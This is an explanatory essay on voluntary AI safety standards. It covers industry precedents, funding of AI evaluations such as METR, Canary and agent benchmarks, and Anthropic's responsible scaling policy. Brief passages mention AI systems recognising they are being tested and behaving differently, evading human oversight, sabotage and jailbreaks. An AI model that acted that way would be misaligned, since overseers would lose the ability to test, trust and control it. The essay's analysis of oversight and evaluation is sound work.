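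The results were discouraging. One analysis von Knebel cites found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers. Another estimated that participating companies' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Officials also inspected participants less often. A 2019 analysis found that outside certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

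Von Knebel still thinks the program probably improved safety overall, partly because large companies taught smaller ones how to control emissions and partly because it changed attitudes within companies. The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the evidence on pollution. The pollution findings give reason to doubt that a lenient standard is at least harmless, though they don't prove that the code made companies worse, since companies with growing problems may have had more reason to join. A lenient standard may do damage if it leads regulators to pay less attention to the industry, even when some members follow it sincerely.

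The code was more successful as a model for law. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the association added a Security Code that ranked plants by risk and required owners to assess their plants' vulnerabilities. The federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, introduced in 2007, adopted much of this procedure. They relied mainly on government inspectors, whereas the industry had used outside verifiers such as firefighters and insurance auditors.

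Congress let the federal program expire on 28 July 2023, two months after Karnofsky's call. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS)*, the agency can no longer inspect plants under the program or make them follow their security plans. The trade publication 3E has reported that leaders of chemical industry associations are pushing to revive it, which fits Karnofsky's idea that companies may come to support a law that resembles what they already do. The program's expiry also shows that a voluntary standard can become law and later lose its legal force.

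### Banks, credit ratings and airlines

In banking, by contrast, public officials wrote the standard. In 1974 the German bank Herstatt collapsed before paying American banks for currency they had sold it. Central bankers from the largest economies then formed the Basel Committee, but they didn't produce their first major accord until 1988. It set how much capital banks should hold against risky assets. The United States pushed for a common rule partly because it feared that Japanese banks were profiting from laxer ones. The committee has no power to enforce its accords, so each country puts them into its own law and checks its own banks. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted them to some degree.

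The Basel case suggests that fear of being undercut can help spread a standard as well as undermine it. A leading country or company that has to be careful gains from making its competitors equally careful. But Grant Thornton's *Basel III Fragmentation* describes how the European Union, Britain and the United States introduced the latest accord with different timetables and exemptions, as governments grew more concerned about their own banks' competitiveness. A speech published by the Bank for International Settlements warned of a "race to the bottom" if countries weaken their rules.

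Stress tests have worked better, according to *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, one of the studies on Karnofsky's list. In a stress test, a regulator describes a severe recession and works out whether a bank would survive it. These tests have spread around the world, including to China, without explicit coordination between central banks. There has been no race to the bottom, even though banks are known for exploiting differences between regulators. However, the study suggests that good legislation will probably pass only after a crisis.

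Credit ratings show how an outside check can make things worse. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors and regulators treated a high rating as proof of safety, but the agencies had badly underestimated the chance that many mortgages would fail at once. As a result, institutions that were supposed to be cautious bought far riskier assets than they realized. The companies selling these assets usually paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency.

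An AI evaluator could fail in a similar way even if everyone involved were honest. If governments, customers and other labs all relied on the same few tests, one mistaken method could lead them all to trust the same dangerous model. Making evaluators independent of the company they assess would remove their bias toward pleasing it, but they could still all make the same mistake.

The most favorable figures come from the airline industry. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) runs a voluntary safety audit, originally meant to help airlines judge partners whose flights they sold as their own. IATA's *IOSA and the Evolution of Global Aviation Safety Standards* (2024) reports 1.40 accidents per million flights since 2005 among airlines on its audit registry, about 60% lower than the 3.49 among other airlines. Not all of this difference can be attributed to the audit, because airlines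 that already have newer aircraft or stricter national regulators may be more likely to seek the audit and pass it.

In 2010, American accident investigators asked whether a private audit might keep safety problems from officials, since airlines could share the results only with current or prospective partners. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, an IATA adviser replied that the scheme had always been voluntary, "was never meant to be 'pseudo-regulatory'", and was supposed to complement the government's work. So a voluntary standard can be useful for decades without becoming law, but in aviation it has always operated alongside regulators who can ground an airline.

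### Did other industries know how to verify safety?

A reader of Karnofsky's call on LessWrong doubted that most of these precedents would be much use. In many industries, people more or less agree on what counts as safe and how to check it, but nobody really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. The reader wanted studies of fields where people had been equally confused when they first wrote standards.

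Standards in other industries were less clear than this suggests. Tarullo (2026) argues that American bank supervision still lacks a clear standard of "safety and soundness". Banks have to take some risks to lend, so supervisors must judge which practices to stop. When a bank fails, people can almost always blame the supervisors, but without a standard it's difficult to say exactly what they should have done. Some supervisory failures are still obvious, and Tarullo cites the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. An AI auditor might likewise recognize gross negligence long before anyone can define safety.

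When Apollo 11 returned, nobody knew whether the moon had life or how to prove that the astronauts weren't carrying it. NASA isolated them for about three weeks as a precaution, but the recovery team had already opened the capsule's hatch at sea, so any dangerous organism might have escaped. The people in charge designed a sensible procedure for an unknown danger, but made an exception when it conflicted with getting the crew out safely.

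The objection is stronger for learning from mistakes. When a bank fails, a plane crashes or a chemical plant leaks, investigators can find out what went wrong and change the rules. Society survives most of these accidents, but Karnofsky worried about a failure that might leave nobody able to make such changes. Drug trials avoid some of this difficulty by testing a product on a limited number of people first, and they can work even when nobody fully understands how the drug acts. But an AI system, unlike a drug, might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

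Another reader, who sat on the committee writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, thought disagreement among experts was a smaller problem than it seemed. If experts can't agree on any method for showing that a type of system is safe, the standard offers no way for that system to comply, and the company can't sell it where the law requires compliance. The reader thought the most unpredictable systems would be the easiest to deal with, because experts would quickly agree that no method was good enough. The Act gives companies some other routes to the market, but the reader said companies using them would still face expert scrutiny.

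This is a good answer for a legal standard, because the company has to prove its case and uncertainty counts against it. Karnofsky's example standard also puts the burden of proof on the lab, which must hold back a dangerous model until it can give strong assurances of alignment. But if those assurances are impossible to provide, the lab would have to hold the model back indefinitely, and because the standard is voluntary, it may abandon the standard instead.

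## Where did the grant money go?

Open Philanthropy spent far more on finding out what AI models can do than on drafting standards. In its largest identifiable effort, it gave out $25 million through a call for proposals between November 2023 and July 2024, mostly to people building tests for AI agents. The paid case studies of other industries cost very little by comparison. METR, the evaluator whose work came closest to Karnofsky's idea of a standard, relied mainly on other donors.

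The funder filed this work under one broad heading, "potential risks from advanced AI", so its records don't include a total for standards. The table lists the grants most directly related to standards and monitoring, along with gifts to RAND, a large American policy research organization.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Alignment Research Center | $265,000 | General support for alignment research |
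| November 2022 | Alignment Research Center | $1,250,000 | General support for alignment research, over two years |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and research on technology and security |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | The same, plus a graduate school and a center for China studies |
| November 2023 to July 2024 | Various, through a call for proposals | $25 million | Tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks |
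| August 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Its Technology and Security Policy Center |
| Before February 2025 | Owain Evans's research group | $838,620, later raised to $1,171,120 | Evaluating whether models have dangerous capabilities |
| April 2025 | Daniel Kang | $265,000 | Tests of how well AI agents can hack |
| September 2025 | RAND | $10 million | Canary, a project to test AI systems, over three years |

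### Did the money follow the strategy?

Of the grants in the table, only the first to the Alignment Research Center definitely predates Karnofsky's strategy essays, which began in August 2022. Open Philanthropy said it made the grant because the center was working on alignment methods that industry could adopt immediately and extend to later systems. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* gives much the same reason for the larger grant in November 2022. Neither explanation mentions standards. The center could have spent general support on Barnes's evaluations team, which it housed at the time, but the funder did not give that as a reason.

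The first RAND gift in the table came in April 2023, two months after Karnofsky wrote that he was nervous about most ways governments could get involved. Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend it, and said it had been impressed by his earlier work in government and research. Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the gift. The gift is consistent with Karnofsky's essay, since training people in technology policy is one way to prepare a government to act later. But Open Philanthropy was betting on Matheny and on better-informed policymakers, and didn't tie the money to any particular standard.

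The link to standards becomes clearer after the essays. In the November 2023 call, Open Philanthropy hoped better tests would help policymakers set safety and security requirements that matched the risks. Its examples of suitable projects included the dangerous-capability tests in Anthropic's new scaling policy. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* argued explicitly that "if-then commitments", the kind of promise found in responsible scaling policies, would only work with accurate tests. The funder also drew on a list of dangerous abilities that Karnofsky had compiled.

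His essays were one possible cause, and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 was another. The funder cited the model's surprisingly rapid progress as a reason for the first call. The funder might have paid for better tests even if nobody had proposed a standard.

### Who paid for ARC Evals and METR?

Barnes's team was still called ARC Evals when it received its first known large grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $3,247,000 for the team, more than for any other applicant in that round. The money was to come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Six advisers estimated how much good extra money would do at each organization, and an algorithm combined their estimates.

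The Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) records a grant of $1,401,000 that July. This is probably the institute's share of the same $3.2 million, so the two figures shouldn't be added. One purpose was to "create metrics that labs can make commitments around", which is a plainer statement of Karnofsky's idea than any in Open Philanthropy's own grants from this period.

In August, Giving What We Can (2023) announced a further $220,000 from the Longtermism Fund, which had 598 donors. Longview Philanthropy, which chooses the fund's grants, cited the team's "strong plan for contributing to AI governance and promising early progress". The plan was to test large new systems before release and require strong guarantees for any that proved dangerous. Giving What We Can later added that Longview considered this one of the most promising and direct ways to influence AI governance.

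Early on, OpenAI and Anthropic let the team test GPT-4 and Claude before release. This was good evidence that labs would cooperate with an outside tester, but it could not show what they would do after a bad result, because the team had concluded that neither model could take even fairly basic steps toward replicating by itself.

Longview's grant was small compared with the millions of dollars the team needed over the following 18 months. Much more money came in October 2024, after the team had become METR, an independent nonprofit. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND, including about $17 million for METR. The Audacious Project, housed at the conference organization TED, is a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. Under the plan in The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024),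 by 2027 any new AI system should be able to undergo rigorous safety evaluations before its release. METR mostly studies what AI agents can do by themselves, while RAND mostly studies how people could misuse AI.

METR now names more than a dozen sources of funding, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Open Philanthropy isn't among the donors it names, though METR says it has many others. METR takes no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access to their models.

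METR has become stricter about donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In a fundraising appeal after the Audacious award, Barnes wrote that METR was open to them as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now says it can't accept any. This protects its independence but leaves it with less money for hiring, and Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited her ability to hire researchers whom the labs were offering rapidly rising pay. One reader of the appeal praised METR but thought small donors should probably give elsewhere, because METR could attract large philanthropists who would otherwise have spent the money less well.

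A conflict of interest partly explains Open Philanthropy's absence. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the 2023 call for tests, was married to Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy disclosed this in a footnote, and Cotra told colleagues in the field that ARC Evals could not apply. This rule kept her from funding her husband's organization, but it also excluded the best-known team in the field from a $25 million program. Cotra has since joined METR's technical staff.

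### A test that could change a skeptic's mind

Open Philanthropy started the 2023 call because experts disagreed about whether AI agents would soon outperform human professionals. Agents are language models connected to tools so that they can carry out tasks in many steps. Most benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, only measured how well a model answered separate questions. Others tested agents in video games or asked them to find simple facts on the web. Experts could still disagree just as much after a model got a perfect score on these. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, skeptics and worried experts had predicted the same scores on some well-known benchmarks.

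Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would worry a skeptic and a low one would reassure a pessimist. It wanted the tasks to resemble real work, with the hardest taking a professional at least a few hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, to give people some warning. As an example of a task nobody could dismiss, it mentioned a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to ask an AI system to make a million dollars.

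Open Philanthropy wanted such tasks enough to accept a benchmark that had as few as ten of them, cost thousands of dollars to run, gave different results on different days and depended on human judgment for its scores. These concessions make sense for persuading experts but suit a standard less well, because a lab told to withhold a valuable model would surely question a score that depended on who was judging.

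Open Philanthropy expected to pay between $300,000 and $3 million per project. New York University received $2,077,350 for a test of cyberattacks, according to Open Philanthropy. Princeton received $1,045,620 for a test of software engineering. A companion call for other research on the effects of language models was much smaller. Coefficient Giving closed it in May 2024 after granting $2 million.

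The British and American government institutes for AI safety soon used two of the benchmarks, Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for laboratory biology, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But Coefficient Giving, which funded the benchmarks, noted that Claude had already matched or beaten humans in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. The benchmarks were useful, but some would remain so for only a year or two.

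### Did the benchmark money speed up AI?

Before the call opened, Cotra wrote to people in the field that better measurements would probably bring superhuman AI at least a little sooner, for instance by revealing commercial uses and attracting investment. She thought the benefits were greater, because the tests could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and make it possible to tie precautions to what models could do.

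She worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic may take it even though most of the others think it is a mistake. So she surveyed 47 relatively senior people who worked on AI risk, and 30 replied. Twenty-five thought the call would do more good than harm or leaned that way, one leaned toward more harm, and four had no idea. Eleven said their first instinct was to feel torn.

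A commenter objected that Cotra should have left the survey to someone independent. She had chosen the recipients herself, the replies weren't anonymous, and she was known to have a lot of influence over funding in their field. The result is still some evidence, because several respondents stated serious doubts under their own names. One feared that tests would give people a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do if they revealed a model was dangerous. Another thought that small training runs were acceptable, but that spending $5 million to train language models in lots of game environments would be bad.

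After Open Philanthropy announced the grants, a critic pointed out that at least two had gone to professors who built AI agents. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the Princeton project, said his goal was to build intelligent agents. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, who received $547,452 for a benchmark of office work on the web, had co-founded All Hands AI, which was developing an open-source software agent called OpenDevin. The two grants came to about $1.6 million, or 6% of the call's total.

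Open Philanthropy had ruled out proposals that were mainly about designing better agents. It accepted that some projects would improve agents incidentally, because a benchmark needs at least one competent agent to show what existing models can do. Max Nadeau, who worked on the call for proposals, had said in a webinar that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the idea of such grants. He argued that it can be right to fund someone's useful work even if their other work does harm, especially when the funder can easily check whether they delivered. He also thought a new benchmark would mostly replace others developers would have aimed for anyway. He wasn't enthusiastic about these particular grants, though, because projects like this are often underwhelming. When the critic compared the grants with the roughly $100,000 that another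 organization was offering someone to lead a benchmark project for six months, Cotton-Barratt said the grants seemed a bit high but fairly normal for academic ones.

The benchmark seems a more likely source of acceleration than the professor's other projects. Narasimhan's group had helped create SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs, and AI companies soon used their scores on it to advertise new models. Developers can use a benchmark that resembles valuable work to see what to improve, and Open Philanthropy had asked for benchmarks of this kind. Keeping some questions private, which the funder recommended in 2025, makes it harder for developers to train on the answers but doesn't stop them from training on similar tasks. Nobody has measured how much time the grants lost or gained, so Cotra's claim that the benefits were greater than the harms remains a judgment.

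### Harder tests and wider calls

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for another round of tests, offering between $200,000 and $5 million per grant, with a deadline of 1 April. It wanted tasks that measured abilities that could contribute directly to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, evading human oversight or carrying out an entire cyberattack. Ideally, the tasks would take world-class experts several days.

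Earlier tests could at best rule out a danger, because a model that failed easy tasks would also fail hard ones. The funder now also wanted tests on which a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could do serious harm. A standard like the one in Karnofsky's Playbook needs this kind of evidence. If a lab has to stop when its model seems dangerous, but a high score only proves that the model is good at the test, the lab can always argue that it should continue.

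Part of the call was about outside evaluators' access to models. The funder expected access to become harder as labs tightened their security, and offered to pay for solutions. Two of Karnofsky's levers conflict here, because every outsider who can examine a model's weights might also leak them.

One reader, Søren, dismissed the labs' safety frameworks as "safety-washing" and thought more tests of this sort would not help anyone make decisions. A staff member replied that labs weren't the main audience for the results and that, in the long term, voluntary frameworks should not determine which models companies release. On this view, the tests would still be useful if voluntary standards failed, because governments could use them too.

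Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance explicitly invited work on safety and security standards for developers, if-then commitments, incident reporting, outside audits and the protection of model weights. First grants would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The money could come from Good Ventures or from more than 20 other philanthropists, so Open Philanthropy's influence extended beyond the money it gave away itself.

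In September 2025, the funder gave RAND $10 million for Canary, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND*, which reproduces the funder's description of the gift. The Audacious Project had backed Canary almost a year earlier.

### How did this compare with alignment and security?

The $25 million call, Evans's group and the Canary gift total about $36 million for testing what models can do. Alignment seems to have received more. In 2025 the funder planned to spend roughly $40 million on a single call for technical safety research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, and said it might spend more if it received enough good proposals. Individual technical research grants could also be large. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records a $5,160,000 grant to that center in November 2022, four times what the Alignment Research Center received that month. Open Philanthropy also gave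 FAR AI $2.4 million for several alignment projects.

The comparison depends on what counts as work on standards. The other three RAND gifts in the table total $22 million, and including them would raise the figure for standards to about $58 million. But most of that money was for training and general policy research. Tests can also help alignment researchers find out whether their methods work.

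Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute had different priorities, at least in early 2023. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund round, Redwood Research, a leading alignment group, received $1,098,000, and ARC Evals received almost three times as much.

Information security is the hardest lever to compare, because the funder counted it as part of AI governance and left much of the RAND money to Matheny's discretion. Some grants that sound like security work are for testing. The New York University benchmark and the one described in Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang* measure how well an AI agent can attack computer systems. They would help a lab decide whether its model was dangerous, but wouldn't protect the model's weights from theft.

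### Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president and a co-founder of Anthropic. She previously worked at OpenAI, where she became a vice president after Karnofsky joined its board. He disclosed on Cold Takes that she owned equity in both companies. When he announced his leave in February 2023, the commenter Ofer asked how he would handle this and pointed out that Open Philanthropy had decided in 2017, under Karnofsky's leadership, to generally stop publishing disclosures of staff relationships.

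Another commenter asked how much of the equity she had legally pledged to charity. Karnofsky answered that she had made a legally non-binding pledge of 80% of her Anthropic shares and had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. He said he often opened meetings by disclosing the conflict, and might limit himself to giving advice without formal power. He added that employees of AI companies would also contribute to standards, and that they had a more direct conflict than he did.

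He also advised METR without pay, but no longer does. In *Holden Karnofsky*, METR discloses the marriage and his financial interest in the two companies, whose models it was evaluating.

In 2024 he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, though he initially stayed on the funder's board. He said he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to clear up confusion about his role in it, especially given his marriage. A reader replied that the conflict of interest was more alarming if he was going to influence national policy, because few people stood to lose more money from a pause in AI development, and asked whether his family would sell the shares.

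Karnofsky said that selling the Anthropic shares was his wife's decision and that she did not plan to sell all of them. Her shares carried voting rights, so giving them up could affect how the company was governed. He also argued that selling would make little difference, since nobody married to the company's president could claim to be impartial. He had said publicly that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he thought almost everything he advocated would reduce the value of the shares, if it affected them at all.

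Karnofsky was right that selling the shares would not have removed the conflict, but it would have made it smaller. His claim about their value is more doubtful. A pause would probably have hurt Anthropic, but rules that resembled its existing practices might have hurt its competitors more. He had listed this as a reason for a lab to adopt a standard early. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he later worked on its scaling policy, so he had the more direct kind of conflict he had described two years before.

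The funder, Coefficient Giving, keeps a list of companies whose shares its employees may not trade, and bans them from trading on confidential information. These rules can't address the broader dependence that The Next Web described in 2026, which is that AI safety money increasingly originates in the same few AI companies, whether it comes from founders, employees or corporate budgets. METR's refusal of donations from lab employees will therefore probably cost it more.

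### Influence in Washington

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared the fellows would steer lawmakers toward distant catastrophes and away from the harm AI was already doing. Fortune (2023) called the influence covert.

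The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new nonprofit. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trained people with technical expertise and helped them find one- or two-year positions in places with little of it. Most worked on AI or biotechnology. The Chronicle also noted that Open Philanthropy, Horizon's first funder, had been an early backer of OpenAI.

The AI researcher Deborah Raji connected the funding to the kind of law that Open Philanthropy's network wanted. The New American, a conservative magazine that repeated much of Politico's report, quoted her argument that a licensing system would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it. Her objection also applies to standards, since requiring outside audits and excellent security costs a large lab relatively little but might stop a small one from competing. Karnofsky's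 example standard would avoid some of this problem by applying only to models that seemed able to replicate on their own, and no company had such a model in 2023.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organization. Its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy and worked that way until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in how Horizon screened, trained or placed the fellows.

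This answers the charge that Open Philanthropy was giving congressional staff instructions, but a funder can also have influence by choosing which organizations grow. Open Philanthropy later named Horizon's fellowship as an example of the training it wanted to support. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected more generally in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that it was improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. Open Philanthropy had strong views about what the AI rules should be, although it would not have profited from stricter rules as a company might.

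RAND had a more visible effect on policy. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action expected from the White House the following week. Matheny had also once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Open Philanthropy recorded its $10.5 million gift to RAND that October, again to be spent at Matheny's discretion. This discretion left him free to reach conclusions the funder disliked, but it also made it hard for outsiders to tell which policy work the money had paid for.

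## What happened when labs adopted standards of this kind?

In 2023, Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and pitch it to AI companies. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September that year, using the if-then form Karnofsky had suggested to labs in February. The company called its sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models it already had, and ASL-3 was stricter. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what protections models that capable would need.

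Labs soon gave less weight to replication, the danger sign in Karnofsky's example standard. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced its replication threshold in October 2024 with a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that a model able to replicate at the level originally considered would not need ASL-3 protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve policies, and only the one from Magic, which builds coding models, names replication as a main threat. Most of the others focus on biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research.

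### Did the other labs follow?

Karnofsky had predicted that refusing to sign would start to look odd once several leading labs had signed. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. In 2023, Wiblin had mentioned Meta as a lab that might not go along. GovAI also counted twelve companies in March 2026.

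Some of the pressure to adopt these policies came from governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined them later. Twelve of the twenty have done so, and IBM and Samsung have published something narrower. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, are not among the twenty. The policies therefore spread to all the leading American labs but not to their main foreign competitors. A higher count would now be weaker evidence of peer pressure, because the law has required some large developers to publish such documents since January 2026.

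Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks peer pressure works mostly through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He said that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Karnofsky predicted something similar about talent, but Amodei's report is one executive's account of his own company's influence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked the idea but worried that applicants might praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the rivals who heard about it.

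The policies also differ a good deal in what they cover.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Protections against misuse of deployed models | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

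METR found that a third of the companies had no conditions for halting development, although Karnofsky's example standard banned scaling as well as deployment. That count came before Anthropic weakened its own conditions in February 2026.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the median company policy a score of about 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54%. The commitments are often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or check afterward whether it kept its word. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described newer and fuller policies from the largest American labs as still having "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. Karnofsky was right that a voluntary standard could spread quickly, but most labs copied the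 format without making demanding commitments.

### Karnofsky's three goals

Karnofsky published his own assessment on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic replaced its policy. He had advised the company on the policy for more than a year and had pushed for its replacement since February 2025. He was therefore defending a change he had led, but he had also seen up close how the old policy worked.

He listed three goals from 2023:

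- Companies would work urgently on protections, because they had publicly said certain models weren't safe without them.
- Regulators would find it easier to require protections that companies already used or had endorsed.
- Companies and governments would come closer to agreeing on how dangerous models were and what to do about it.

He thought the policies had helped with the second goal, mainly by inspiring laws that require companies to have such a policy. They had not led to laws that require ambitious protections or a pause.

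Karnofsky saw some success on the third goal. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report to explain to its board and the public why it believed it met its own standard. Staff who later wanted to loosen a protection would point out that they'd have to justify it in the next update. Anthropic (2026) was more negative about the same goal, writing that using its thresholds to build consensus had mostly not worked. The two verdicts are compatible because Karnofsky was largely describing how people inside the company reasoned about risk, while Anthropic had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act.

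Most of his evidence concerns the first goal, and it varies a lot from one kind of protection to another.

### Stronger filters, mixed security

The clearest gain was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Anthropic built filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believed that researchers prioritized these filters largely because of pressure from the policy.

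Engineers had to fit the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to the models used the same filters. These people worked in different departments and disagreed about how dangerous the models were. The policy gave them a shared goal that the leadership had publicly endorsed, and a Responsible Scaling Officer whose staff followed up on it. Karnofsky thought that without something very much like the policy, only some departments would have cared and the protection would have been weak.

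He was less sure that the filters deserved so much effort, and pointed out that they address a smaller danger than the ones his readers worried about most. It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Some other companies have built similar filters, perhaps because of Anthropic's example and perhaps because no AI company wants a customer to make a biological weapon with its product.

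The results for security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and focus on preventing theft of model weights. One measure limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the weights. Karnofsky called this a reasonable bet, but he worried that the company had neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

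Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant that even a technically skilled employee with permission to use the weights could not steal them. Karnofsky considered this unrealistic in the time available. Others had a less demanding standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic would probably have met even without the limits on data transfer.

Anthropic settled the question on 14 May 2025 by excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard, and it activated ASL-3 later that month. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The reason is plausible, but the change shows how much freedom a company has when it writes the standard, interprets it and decides whether it has passed.

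### A target nobody expected to reach

The next level of protection had a much worse effect. Anthropic had said little about ASL-4 and ASL-5, but people generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would need such protection within two years. RAND had concluded that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

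Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to meet the requirement in time unless it paused AI development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect was similar. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. The threat of a pause also created the pressure Karnofsky had felt to judge the models harmless.

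He concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compared this to running five kilometers, which he does faster when he aims for a personal record than for a world record. The original thresholds were based instead on what protections would make the risk low. In 2023, he had assumed that companies would object to anything impossible, and that agreeing on what was desirable was useful even if nobody knew how to achieve it. He hadn't expected people to treat a first draft as firm promises that were very hard to revise.

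This is a serious problem for the kind of standard Karnofsky had proposed. A requirement strict enough to ensure safety may be impossible to meet, which would push the company toward denial or toward abandoning the requirement, while one that the company can meet may leave the danger in place. Karnofsky chose achievable goals for Anthropic because he wanted to reduce the risk as much as possible without imposing too great a burden. He did not believe that voluntary policies could make the risk low.

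### The grey zone

A policy with thresholds also depends on people being able to tell when a model has crossed one. Karnofsky found a "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, but nobody can make a convincing case that it is high.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of its models helping people make biological weapons was low, though it wasn't certain that the protections were needed. More than nine months later, after much more research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests, but knowing the right answers doesn't prove that a model could guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work. The company supported a large trial in which people did such work, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are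 available by the time a study like this is finished.

A made-up trial shows why the answer can stay unclear. Suppose 100 beginners attempt a difficult procedure, half of them with a model's help. Two succeed without the model and four with it, so the success rate doubles from 4% to 8%. But with so few successes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 5 to plus 13 percentage points. The model might be useless, or it might have raised a beginner's chances from 4% to 17%, so a company could not use this result to reassure a worried critic or to alarm a skeptical official.

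Anthropic was having similar trouble with automated AI research. Its old policy required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) said on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. It had promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for all such models anyway, so that less would depend on that judgment.

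It made sense for Anthropic to add the filters without proof of danger, because they caused only some inconvenience and it could keep selling its models. A pause would be a far greater burden, and it would reduce the risk much more if other developers joined in. Those developers and their governments would want evidence that the danger was real, which Anthropic didn't have. Karnofsky came to think it had been a mistake in 2023 to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough for serious risk to be prevented, but late enough for governments to respond.

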